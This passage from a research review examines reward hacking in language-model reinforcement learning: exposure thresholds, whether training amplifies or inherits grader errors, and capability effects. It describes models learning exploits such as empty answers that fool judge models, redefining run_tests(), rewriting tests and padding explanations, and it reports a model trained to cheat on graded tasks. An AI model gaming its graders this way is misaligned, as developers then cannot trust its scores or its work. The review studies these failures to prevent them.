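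Switching between the faulty grader and the perfect one had a similar effect. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader on one step in ten, a trigger that had caused collapse still caused it, only slightly more slowly. Using the perfect grader on every second step prevented the collapse.

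## How rare a loophole can be and still be found

Egashira and colleagues planted trigger phrases that were common enough for training to encounter the grader's fault in the first step. Most exploits are much rarer at the start of training. If training never finds the rare ones, premise 3 of the error-rate argument holds for them, no matter how much reward they would earn.

A loophole can be rare because it exists on only a few tasks, or because it exists on every task but requires an answer that the model almost never writes. Most experiments include the loophole on every task and vary how often the model writes that answer.

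### From one lucky attempt to a habit

To learn an exploit, a model has to write it in at least one rollout, the grader has to accept it, and the reward has to stand out from the others in its group.

Exposure combines the first two conditions. For a training step with N rollouts, it is

E = N · p · c

where p is the exploit's propensity and c is how often the grader accepts it. In words: the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts, an exploit that the model writes in 2 percent of its answers and the grader accepts 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. An exploit that the grader always accepts, but that the model writes only once in 10,000 answers, earns one reward about every 39 steps.

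How much each reward counts depends on the rest of the group. Take eight rollouts, one of them an exploit that the grader accepts. If the seven honest attempts all fail, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.47, using the sample standard deviation. If five of the honest attempts pass, the grader has accepted six of the eight rollouts, and the exploit gets only 0.54. Both figures follow from

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

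where q is the share of the group that the grader accepts. The exploit and its reward are the same in both cases, but the reward counts 4.6 times as much on the harder task.

### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a model will learn. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a judge model as the only source of reward. They sorted the empty answers that judges had accepted in earlier audits into 14 patterns, such as a lone brace, the words "Thought process:" or a fake system message. Before each run, they measured how often the judge accepted each pattern and how often the starting model wrote it, and recorded the exposures.

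Left alone, the model wrote any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, or about 1 in 9,200. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 of them per step of 256 rollouts, on average. In a run against a judge with known weaknesses, the unprepared model produced 5 such answers in 76,800. No exploit took hold in that run or in three more control runs against the most vulnerable judge.

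The researchers therefore deliberately raised the propensities. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some of them with examples of the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the answers, and together the patterns replaced about a quarter. The results show what happens once a model already writes an exploit fairly often, but not how often ordinary models reach that point.

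The 36 main runs, including the three controls, lasted 300 steps each and used seven judges in all. An exploit counted as having taken hold when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and the highest propensity in only 2. These runs began from three fine-tuned models, so they are not fully independent.

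In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate. The pattern with the higher exposure took hold first every time. Three of the runs show how the two factors trade off:

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted | Exposure | Took hold |
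|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of expertise | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

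Exposure also helps explain why the model that Huang and colleagues trained exploited the fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, but not the original judge. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting models against both judges. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original, and it was the only model whose exposure against the original ever exceeded 1.92.

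That figure was the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 or higher, and an exploit took hold in 12 of them. None took hold in the other eight. As the reachability reply predicts, even a large loophole can go unused. The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone brace on 84.7 percent of problems, but no exploit took hold in the run whose starting model had seen the brace in only 0.3 percent of its fine-tuning examples.

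Still, 1.92 is probably not a general limit. Each pattern that took hold in the main runs had first received between 234 and 804 rewards, and the waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. On the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted, a pattern with an exposure of 1 would need about 280 of the run's 300 steps, so it is hard to tell whether an exploit that hasn't taken hold by the end is too rare to learn or only needs more time. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the weaker pattern later displaced the stronger one, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. The judge accepted it more often, which became decisive once the first exploit filled most of each group.

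### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues split their problems into hard ones, which the model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Every exploit that took hold did so on hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven pairs had an exploit only in the run on hard problems, and none had one only in the run on easy problems. Some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4 on easy problems and still did not take hold.

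The group-of-eight calculation partly explains this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. A rewarded exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

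On average, GRPO strengthens a pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone brace about three times as often as ordinary answers to hard problems, but about as often as ordinary answers to easy ones. A score that accounts for this separated the patterns that took hold from the others slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked the unused patterns on easy problems low.

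Lyu and colleagues didn't test loopholes that exist on only a few tasks, but the same reasoning can apply to them. Suppose a model tries an exploit without knowing where it works. On a task with the loophole, the exploit passes and the other seven rollouts fail, so the exploit gets 2.47. On a task without the loophole, the exploit fails and one honest attempt passes, so the exploit gets −0.35. Tasks on which every rollout fails have no effect. Among the remaining tasks, gains and losses balance when the exploit works on one in eight. If the loophole is rarer than that, training discourages the exploit.

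If a model tries to exploit a loophole without knowing which tasks have it, premise 3 has a sound basis, and a loophole on 1 percent of tasks is probably harmless. Rarity offers little protection if the model can tell which tasks have the loophole, or if it writes special-case code only after a test fails, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### Exploits that spread from lower starting rates

In other experiments, exploits have spread from exposures well below 1.92. In one open testbed, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its program, but not that defining its own run_tests() would replace the real one. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. With 256 rollouts per step, that is at most 0.23 rewards per step, about an eighth of the lowest successful exposure in the judge experiments. Yet in every ordinary run the model learned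 to hack within 80 to 100 steps. At its starting rate, it would have collected only about 20 rewards by then. After training, it tried to replace the function in about 93 percent of its answers.

This is better evidence for the threshold argument than the seeded runs, because nobody had shown the model the exploit. But the result depends on the training settings. The learning rate was 70 times that of Lyu and colleagues, although the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate. Each group had 16 rollouts instead of 8, which raises the advantage of a group's only success from 2.47 to 3.75. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

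In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts. Most of the runs used the same loophole, but in the other 20 a program could pass by handling only the examples in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step in which at least half of the rollouts hacked. The hacking rate before training didn't determine the onset by itself, since one model with a higher rate took longer to reach it than another with a lower rate. For the same starting model, the onset also varied with the learning rate, the number of rollouts per task and the order of the tasks.

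Chance also affected when hacking began. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings, the average error was 23.5 percent. A simulator reduced the error to 11.3 percent. For each exercise, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, samples simulated rollouts, and updates the probabilities in a way learned from ten real runs of a smaller model. The researchers used it to choose four orderings of the exercises that looked safer. In real training with the loophole still open, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

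Exposure ranked the patterns well in Lyu and colleagues' comparison, but those patterns competed within one run, with the same learning rate and problems. Exposure doesn't predict how long a pattern will take to emerge in other models and settings. Frequency can also mislead within a run. When Deng and colleagues put example tests in the prompt, most of the wrong programs that passed only those tests were at first ordinary failed attempts. Clear hard-coding was much rarer but eventually dominated, probably because it can help on every exercise, while a bug that happens to pass helps on only one.

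Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company's account of its own experiments, claims that no exploit is too rare to be found. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of a single word. They trained a separate model for each word, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Expected rewards in the first step | Steps until half the answers contained it |
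|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The table supports a weaker claim, that a starting share as low as about 1 in 600 delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The table includes no rarer words. All the starting shares are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. The conditions also favored the exploit, because the story prompt had no other requirements competing with the rewarded word.

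When Prime Intellect added such requirements and rewarded the word "silver", the word took between 38 and 77 steps to appear in half of the answers. It spread fastest when the model had to meet every requirement at once, which it almost never managed, and slowest when the model could improve gradually. This fits the result on hard problems. But the word also spread quickly, in 47 steps, when the visible task was so easy that the model always succeeded. A secret bonus raises the reward even for a perfect answer, whereas an exploit earns nothing extra from a pass-or-fail grader on a task the model has already solved.

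In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks and planted a loophole by adding a bonus for a particular feature, such as self-praise or a certain format. The model learned to collect the bonus in six of eight settings, beginning between step 68 and step 478. It never did in the other two, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare in that kind of task. Among the six, hacking tended to begin later when the feature had rarely accompanied good answers early in training. Conditional advantage had a similar effect in the experiments with planted phrases.

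### An extrapolation to longer runs

Nobody has measured how rare an exploit can be and still take hold in a very long run, but the reward counts from the judge experiments allow a rough extrapolation. If an exploit takes hold once it has earned a fixed number of rewards, between 234 and 804, then its minimum frequency is that number divided by the total number of answers the grader marks during the run.

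| Run | Graded answers | Minimum if 234 rewards are enough | Minimum if it takes 804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 76,800 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 96 |
| Length of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run | 5.3 million | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Hypothetical very large run | 100 million | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

These are frequencies of rewarded exploits among all answers, so they already include the grader's acceptance rate. They suggest that a small experiment can make an exploit look safer than it is. The unprepared model wrote one of the 14 empty patterns in about 1 of 9,200 answers, and none of the patterns became common. At that rate, a judge that accepted all 14 would reward them about 580 times in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which is within the range that was enough for an exploit to become common in the seeded runs.

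The extrapolation depends on several assumptions:

- **Rewards add up over long gaps.** At 1 in 23,000, a run with 512 answers per step would reward the exploit about once every 44 steps, and the updates in between might undo the effect. Lyu and colleagues found that seeded patterns fade unless the judge accepts them. The phrase "let me verify" earned about 15 rewards in its first step and still died out.
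- **Each reward has the same effect.** A single answer usually has less influence on an update when the batch is larger. DeepSeek's batches were twice as large as those in the judge experiments, so twice as many rewards might be necessary.
- **The model and the learning rate don't matter much.** The run_tests() loophole suggests that they do. If about 20 rewards were enough, the minimum for a run of DeepSeek's length would be around 1 in 270,000.
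- **The exploit stays useful.** It has to work on most tasks, and the tasks have to remain hard enough for its reward to stand out.

The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but how they change with the length of the run matters more to premise 3 than their exact values. If rewards accumulate, a run a hundred times as long can find exploits a hundred times rarer. An exploit that a model writes once in 100 million attempts would still be too rare to find in all three cases.

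### Where the first attempts come from

Fine-tuning data can supply the first attempts without anyone intending it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open models on their arithmetic puzzles. With reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's accepted attempts, including the 1.2 percent that were cheats. Developers commonly select training examples this way, by outcome.

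After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, so contamination of about 1 percent is enough only for some models. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. All three models tested began cheating latest with 5 percent.

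The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without examples, always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A few examples may therefore raise a model's propensity for one exploit far more than for others. Real training data can contain such examples too, as the special-cased patches in Rajan's audits show.

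Researchers can also deliberately supply the exploit, as Anthropic did with hints and documents in its production study. EleutherAI had trouble getting models to hack without such help. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with a clue in the problem description, and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. In one run, the measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that rise came from genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

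A model may know how to carry out an exploit and not try it. EleutherAI fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, on half of the exploit types and tested them on the other half. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. Exposure depends on what a model does without being asked, so the same grader would probably be riskier for GPT-OSS, although the two models were about equally able to find its faults.

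Ray's automated search shows how easily someone who already has a list of likely exploits can find a fault in a checker. Ray drew answers from a fixed pool of templates written to fool a checker and submitted them to deliberately faulty checkers. The search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on structured tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. In the main tests, the tool-call checker accepted 86.9 percent of the pool's answers, and at that rate two random draws succeed 98 percent of the time. Ray trained no language model, so the search doesn't show how soon a model would write an exploit.

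To use exposure as a safety check, developers have to measure a model's propensities before training, which is difficult for rare exploits. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to measure them in GPT-OSS-20B as supervised fine-tuning gradually taught it to exploit graders. At the first checkpoint, the model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The researchers tried to estimate such rates from fewer samples by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit and correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low.

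One reason is that most early exploits looked accidental. At an early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, the share was 16.7 percent of 192 exploits. The estimation method looked for deliberate exploits, while the first ones mostly came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. The trend in the estimates did identify which exploits would become common, but EleutherAI considers that test too easy because it mostly separated a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

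Plain sampling avoids this bias but requires many attempts. As a rule of thumb, if an exploit doesn't appear in n attempts, its true frequency is probably below 3/n. Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were enough for a 300-step run, because a pattern absent from all of them would have had an exposure of at most 0.19. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 23,000 would take about 68,000 attempts with no exploit, and would work only for exploits the developer knows how to recognize.

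## Whether training amplifies accepted errors or only inherits them

Even before training, a model often writes some wrong answers that its grader accepts. These earn the same reward as correct answers, and researchers disagree about what training does to them. Some think training makes accepted answers more common without changing the share that are wrong (inheritance). Others think it also raises that share (amplification). The error-rate argument is stronger under inheritance, because a low error rate is less reassuring if training multiplies the few errors a grader makes.

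### The result behind inheritance

The inheritance account has a mathematical basis, which Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as a baseline for their experiments. It applies to training that maximizes

average reward − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. If the starting model gives an answer y with probability π₀(y), and the grader gives it the reward r(y), the best probability for that answer is

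π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: training multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Two answers with the same reward must therefore have the same ratio π/π₀, so their relative odds are the same as under π₀.

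Suppose a model solves a task correctly in 8 percent of attempts, gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts in 2 percent, and fails in the rest.

| Weight of the penalty | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 36% | 9% | 55% | 20% |
| β = 0.2 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 20% |
| β close to 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

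Even if training only inherits accepted errors, they can become much more common. The wrong share of accepted answers stays the same, but the accepted wrong answer rises from 2 percent of all attempts to as much as 20 percent. The result can be much worse on harder tasks. If a model solves a task correctly once in 10,000 attempts and gets a wrong answer accepted once in 100, about 99 percent of its accepted answers are wrong before training. Training that preserves this mix would produce a model that almost always gives the wrong answer.

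Pooling accepted answers across tasks can also make inherited errors look amplified. Suppose a model passes one task 90 percent of the time, always with correct answers, and another 10 percent of the time, with wrong answers in half of those passes. In the pool, 5 percent of accepted answers are wrong. If training then raises both pass rates to 100 percent without changing the wrong share on either task, the pooled figure rises to 25 percent. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating the wrong share for each task and averaging over the tasks, which gives 25 percent both before and after training.

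Actual training may never reach the optimum that the formula describes, and many developers use a small penalty or none. Even on a single task, ordinary gradient steps can change the mix. If two accepted answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the grader accepts a share V of all attempts, the logarithm of their odds changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

The more common answer therefore increases its lead over the other, and the effect fades as the model's pass rate approaches 100%. The answer that starts out ahead benefits whether it is correct or an exploit.

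### The same tasks with weak and strict tests

The best evidence for inheritance comes from an experiment by Zhang, who fixed the main question and the criteria for answering it before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open coding model, on 250 MBPP exercises. One set of runs based the reward on the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other on MBPP+, which has about 105 per exercise. Neither set used a KL penalty, and everything else was the same. Each set had five runs of 400 steps.

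Zhang then evaluated the models on 292 other exercises, using strict tests for both. The models trained with strict tests did 0.20 percentage points better. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both versions improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second collection.

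The weak tests inflated the training reward. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more than models trained on the strict tests, with no comparable difference in ability on new exercises. Some of the extra reward went to wrong programs, and some went to acceptable programs that the strict tests rejected. When Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the strict tests, 47.6 percent were wrong. An earlier version of the checking rules had put the figure at 68.8 percent.

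If training had amplified these errors, the share of false positives among rewarded programs should have grown. It was 14.5 percent early in training and 15.2 percent late, a difference small enough to be chance. The model could have learned from the errors, because in 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, and all the positive advantage went to programs that the strict tests reject.

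Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per exercise and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the strict ones. This count predicted which exercises would produce rewarded false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises it flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. Of the 11 recurring wrong outputs Zhang examined from training, nine were at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.

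Zhang found no sign of special-casing or tampering among the false positives. On the exercise with the most false positives, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs, so the model had not settled on one it could repeat for reward.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed the same overall pattern. Zhang also ran both for 800 steps, with three runs of each version, and again found no growth. This is good evidence of no growth in the DeepSeek model, but the test on the Meta model was weak because it would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run nearly two-thirds of the time.

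One exploratory result points the other way. On new exercises with weak original tests, the Qwen models trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse than those trained on strict tests. But the DeepSeek models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction, so the finding may not mean much.

These results support the error-rate argument's conclusion on a real test suite that makes many mistakes. But Zhang limits the claim to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and runs of the length tested. The experiment also can't reliably detect a true loss smaller than 1.5 points. Since the false positives were mostly ordinary bugs or disputed cases, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model starts training with an exploit that works on many tasks.

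### When many tasks accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested that case on a task small enough that they could compute the exact probability of every answer. Their model, a network with about 100,000 parameters, multiplied pairs of digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99, or about 1 percent.

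The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one problem to all 64. They had first taught the model to give the designated wrong answers occasionally. Before reinforcement learning, it was right 44.1 percent of the time, and 12.8 percent of its accepted answers were wrong.

When each problem had its own wrong answer, the wrong share after training was 0.025 and true accuracy was 97.4 percent. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the wrong share was 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0 percent. The grader's error rate was the same in both cases, so the difference could not have been predicted from it. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the false-positive rate and the number of problems sharing an error, each over an eightfold range. The number of problems sharing an error explained 43 percent of the variation in the odds of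 a wrong answer, and the false-positive rate explained 12 percent.

The average of 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification by itself, because the ten runs behind it ended between 0.02 and 0.56 and their median of 0.11 was below the starting value. Other training settings gave a much clearer result. The table shows how much the wrong share changed from its starting value. Adam is a standard method for computing updates, and the step size (or learning rate) controls how large they are.

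| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size selected by reward | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, step size 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO, eight rollouts per problem | −0.103 | +0.663 |

Whether training makes accepted errors more or less common depends on the step size. When problems shared a wrong answer, training at three different step sizes earned almost the same reward from the grader, and Li and colleagues used the smallest, 0.001, for their main result. The change at that step size was uncertain, but at three times that size training strongly amplified the error in all ten runs. At still larger step sizes, even wrong answers that passed on only one problem became more common, and accuracy collapsed. In every setting where training didn't break down, though, the share of wrong answers ended higher when many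 problems shared the error than when few did.

### Why rejections on other tasks matter

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task can change its answers on the others. If a task's grader accepts a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely on other tasks too. Rejecting the answer has the opposite effect.

A simple case shows how these effects balance. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every task, and the grader accepts that answer on a share u of the tasks. On each task, the grader accepts a share V of all attempts. Without division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. The average push on the wrong answer is therefore

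u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training favors the wrong answer if it passes more often than the model's attempts do on average, and the push toward it is the difference between the two rates. If the wrong answer passes on 30 percent of tasks and the model passes on 50 percent, the push is −0.2. If the model passes on only 10 percent, the push is +0.2. A wrong answer can therefore spread early in training and decline later, as the model improves. The group-of-eight calculation in the previous section gave the same balance.

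Whether a model tends to give a wrong answer on the tasks that accept it matters more than how many tasks accept it, because a model rarely gives the same wrong answer equally often on every task. In the main experiment, when a quarter of the problems accepted the same wrong answer, 68 percent of the model's tendency to give it was already on those problems, which left few rejections to discourage it.

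In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often on all 64 problems. Training then made that answer less common, even when the grader accepted it on half the problems. This supports the earlier point that rare loopholes are safer when a model can't tell where they work.

To check that shared parameters caused the effect, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network and trained the copies separately. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the copies reached 95.9 percent accuracy.

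The formula gives the direction of one influence on training, but Li and colleagues found other effects of about the same size, so it can't predict how common an exploit will end up. Their network is also tiny, and they taught it the wrong answers instead of letting it discover them. In a language model, a shared error is more likely to be a method, such as exiting before the tests run, than an identical string.

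### Two repairs that remove the same number of errors

Li and colleagues used the same setup to compare two ways of repairing a grader. On each of 64 problems, the unrepaired grader accepted two wrong answers, one that it accepted on every problem and one that it accepted only on that problem. One repair made the grader reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all 64 problem-specific answers. Each repair removed 64 pairs of a problem and an accepted wrong answer, so the two would score the same in an audit that counts errors.

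With a step size of 0.003, models trained after the shared error was removed were 38 percentage points more accurate (interval 22 to 55) than models trained after the other repair. With a step size of 0.001, the gap was 8 points (98.7 versus 90.9 percent). The grader's own reward was at least 0.973 in all four cases, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the problem.

Sharing parameters across problems did not cause all of the gap. A control model with separate parameters for each problem still showed a gap of 6 points, because the starting model gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 32 points for sharing at the larger step size and 2 points at the smaller one, which may be chance.

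A stronger KL penalty makes the trained model inherit more of its original errors, as the formula predicts, but this can lower accuracy. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty suppressed these errors and reached about 98 percent accuracy. With β at 0.3, the model kept its original mix of answers and reached only 82.1 percent.

### Losses measured against an exact reward

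Zhang had to judge programs with a stricter but imperfect test suite. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can compute each answer's true reward. The model is given a request from an AI agent and the rule-based decision to allow or block it, and has to explain which of ten features of the request caused the decision. Since the rules are a program, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the others.

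They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact reward and against several faulty versions of it. Its true score on new sets of rules was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
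| Rewards including the right features, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The grader in the second row can't detect padding, because citing extra features never makes an explanation less sufficient. The model learned to cite seven or eight features where three might have been enough. In the run that ended at 0.667, the faulty grader gave the model 0.940 while the model's true score fell. A second grader that ignored extra features had the same effect.

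Here training amplified a habit the model already had, since it cited five or six features early in training. The inheritance formula doesn't rule this out, because it preserves the relative frequencies only of answers with the same reward. An explanation that lists nearly every feature is more likely to include enough of them than a short one, so padding earns more reward on average.

Random errors also did more damage here than in most of the experiments described earlier. One reason is that the errors affected each of the ten features separately, so at a rate of 15 percent, about 80 percent of the model's explanations had at least one feature misread. The graders that did little or no harm sometimes gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. For example, removing one rule changed the grader's decision on about 10 percent of all possible requests, yet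 training still worked.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with different software, different settings and a second model. In all ten runs, the grader that couldn't detect padding led to a lower true score than the exact reward did, and the difference was clear in seven. But the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and changes to the model's settings or the length of training didn't explain why the losses were smaller. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The task is also narrow, and the researchers trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

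### Spread to other graded tasks

In Li and colleagues' experiment, an error spread only as an identical answer. Anthropic looked for broader spread in an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, which the blog Astral Codex Ten describes. The researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. According to the blog, many tasks in such environments were malformed or impossible, so they mainly rewarded attempts to cheat.

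Hacker Opus also cheated outside its training environments. It chose to hack in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic collected dozens of other examples. But on behavioral tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

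Astral Codex Ten concludes that the misbehavior spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks without changing the model's conduct elsewhere. If so, the model learned something more general than a list of exploits, but applied it only where there were signs of grading. Every task in verifiable-reward training is graded, so that limit would give little protection during training. The blog doesn't report hacking rates or how many of the environments were faulty. The study therefore supports the view that training on a large number of bad tasks amplifies accepted errors, but it can't show whether a few would have the same effect.

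### When each account holds

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree partly because some errors worked on more tasks than others. The bugs in Zhang's experiment were specific to individual exercises, and their share stayed flat. The rewritten tests in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment and the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues planted worked on every task, and often spread. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how much of each model's tendency to make an error in those studies fell on tasks that accepted it.

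The fit is also imperfect. In the multiplication experiment, errors that worked on one problem usually became rarer, whereas Zhang's persisted, probably because the wrong programs had little in common. When the grader rejects a bug on one exercise, the update may do little to discourage a quite different bug on another.

Whether training amplifies an error depends not only on how widely the error works but also on the size of the updates, the model's exposure to the error and its ability to recognize vulnerable tasks. When errors are random, as in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training doesn't favor any particular wrong answer.

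Inheritance is therefore most plausible when bugs are scattered, the model can often solve the affected tasks honestly, and updates are moderate. Amplification is most likely when a model already uses one method that passes on many tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting faulty tasks can't distinguish these cases. A better audit would sample the starting model, group its accepted wrong answers by method, and record how often each method passes and fails. Li and colleagues suggest making this kind of measurement with the training records that Zhang released. Zhang also says that, at larger scale or in longer runs, a rising share of groups where every accepted program is a false positive would count against inheritance.

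## Whether more capable models use smaller loopholes, and whether repair keeps up

Most of the models in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Premise 4 of the error-rate argument is that rare errors should still produce little gaming as models become much stronger. Capability changes the incentive to game the grader in three ways, not all in the same direction.

### Three effects of capability

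A stronger model fails less often, so an exploit has fewer failures to turn into passes, but the model can also construct exploits that a weaker model couldn't. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that its reasoning models had become better at exploiting flaws in tasks and rewards as they became more capable. Developers also train stronger models on more rollouts, which give rare exploits more chances to earn a reward, and on harder tasks, where honest attempts fail more often.

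The earlier formula shows how these effects trade off. If the grader never rejects correct work, gaming adds (1 − s)a to the average reward, where 1 − s is the share of tasks the model can't solve honestly and a is the share of those it can exploit. The values below are invented.

| Model and tasks | s | a | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Stronger model, same exploits | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
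| Stronger model, five times as many exploits | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Same stronger model, harder tasks | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

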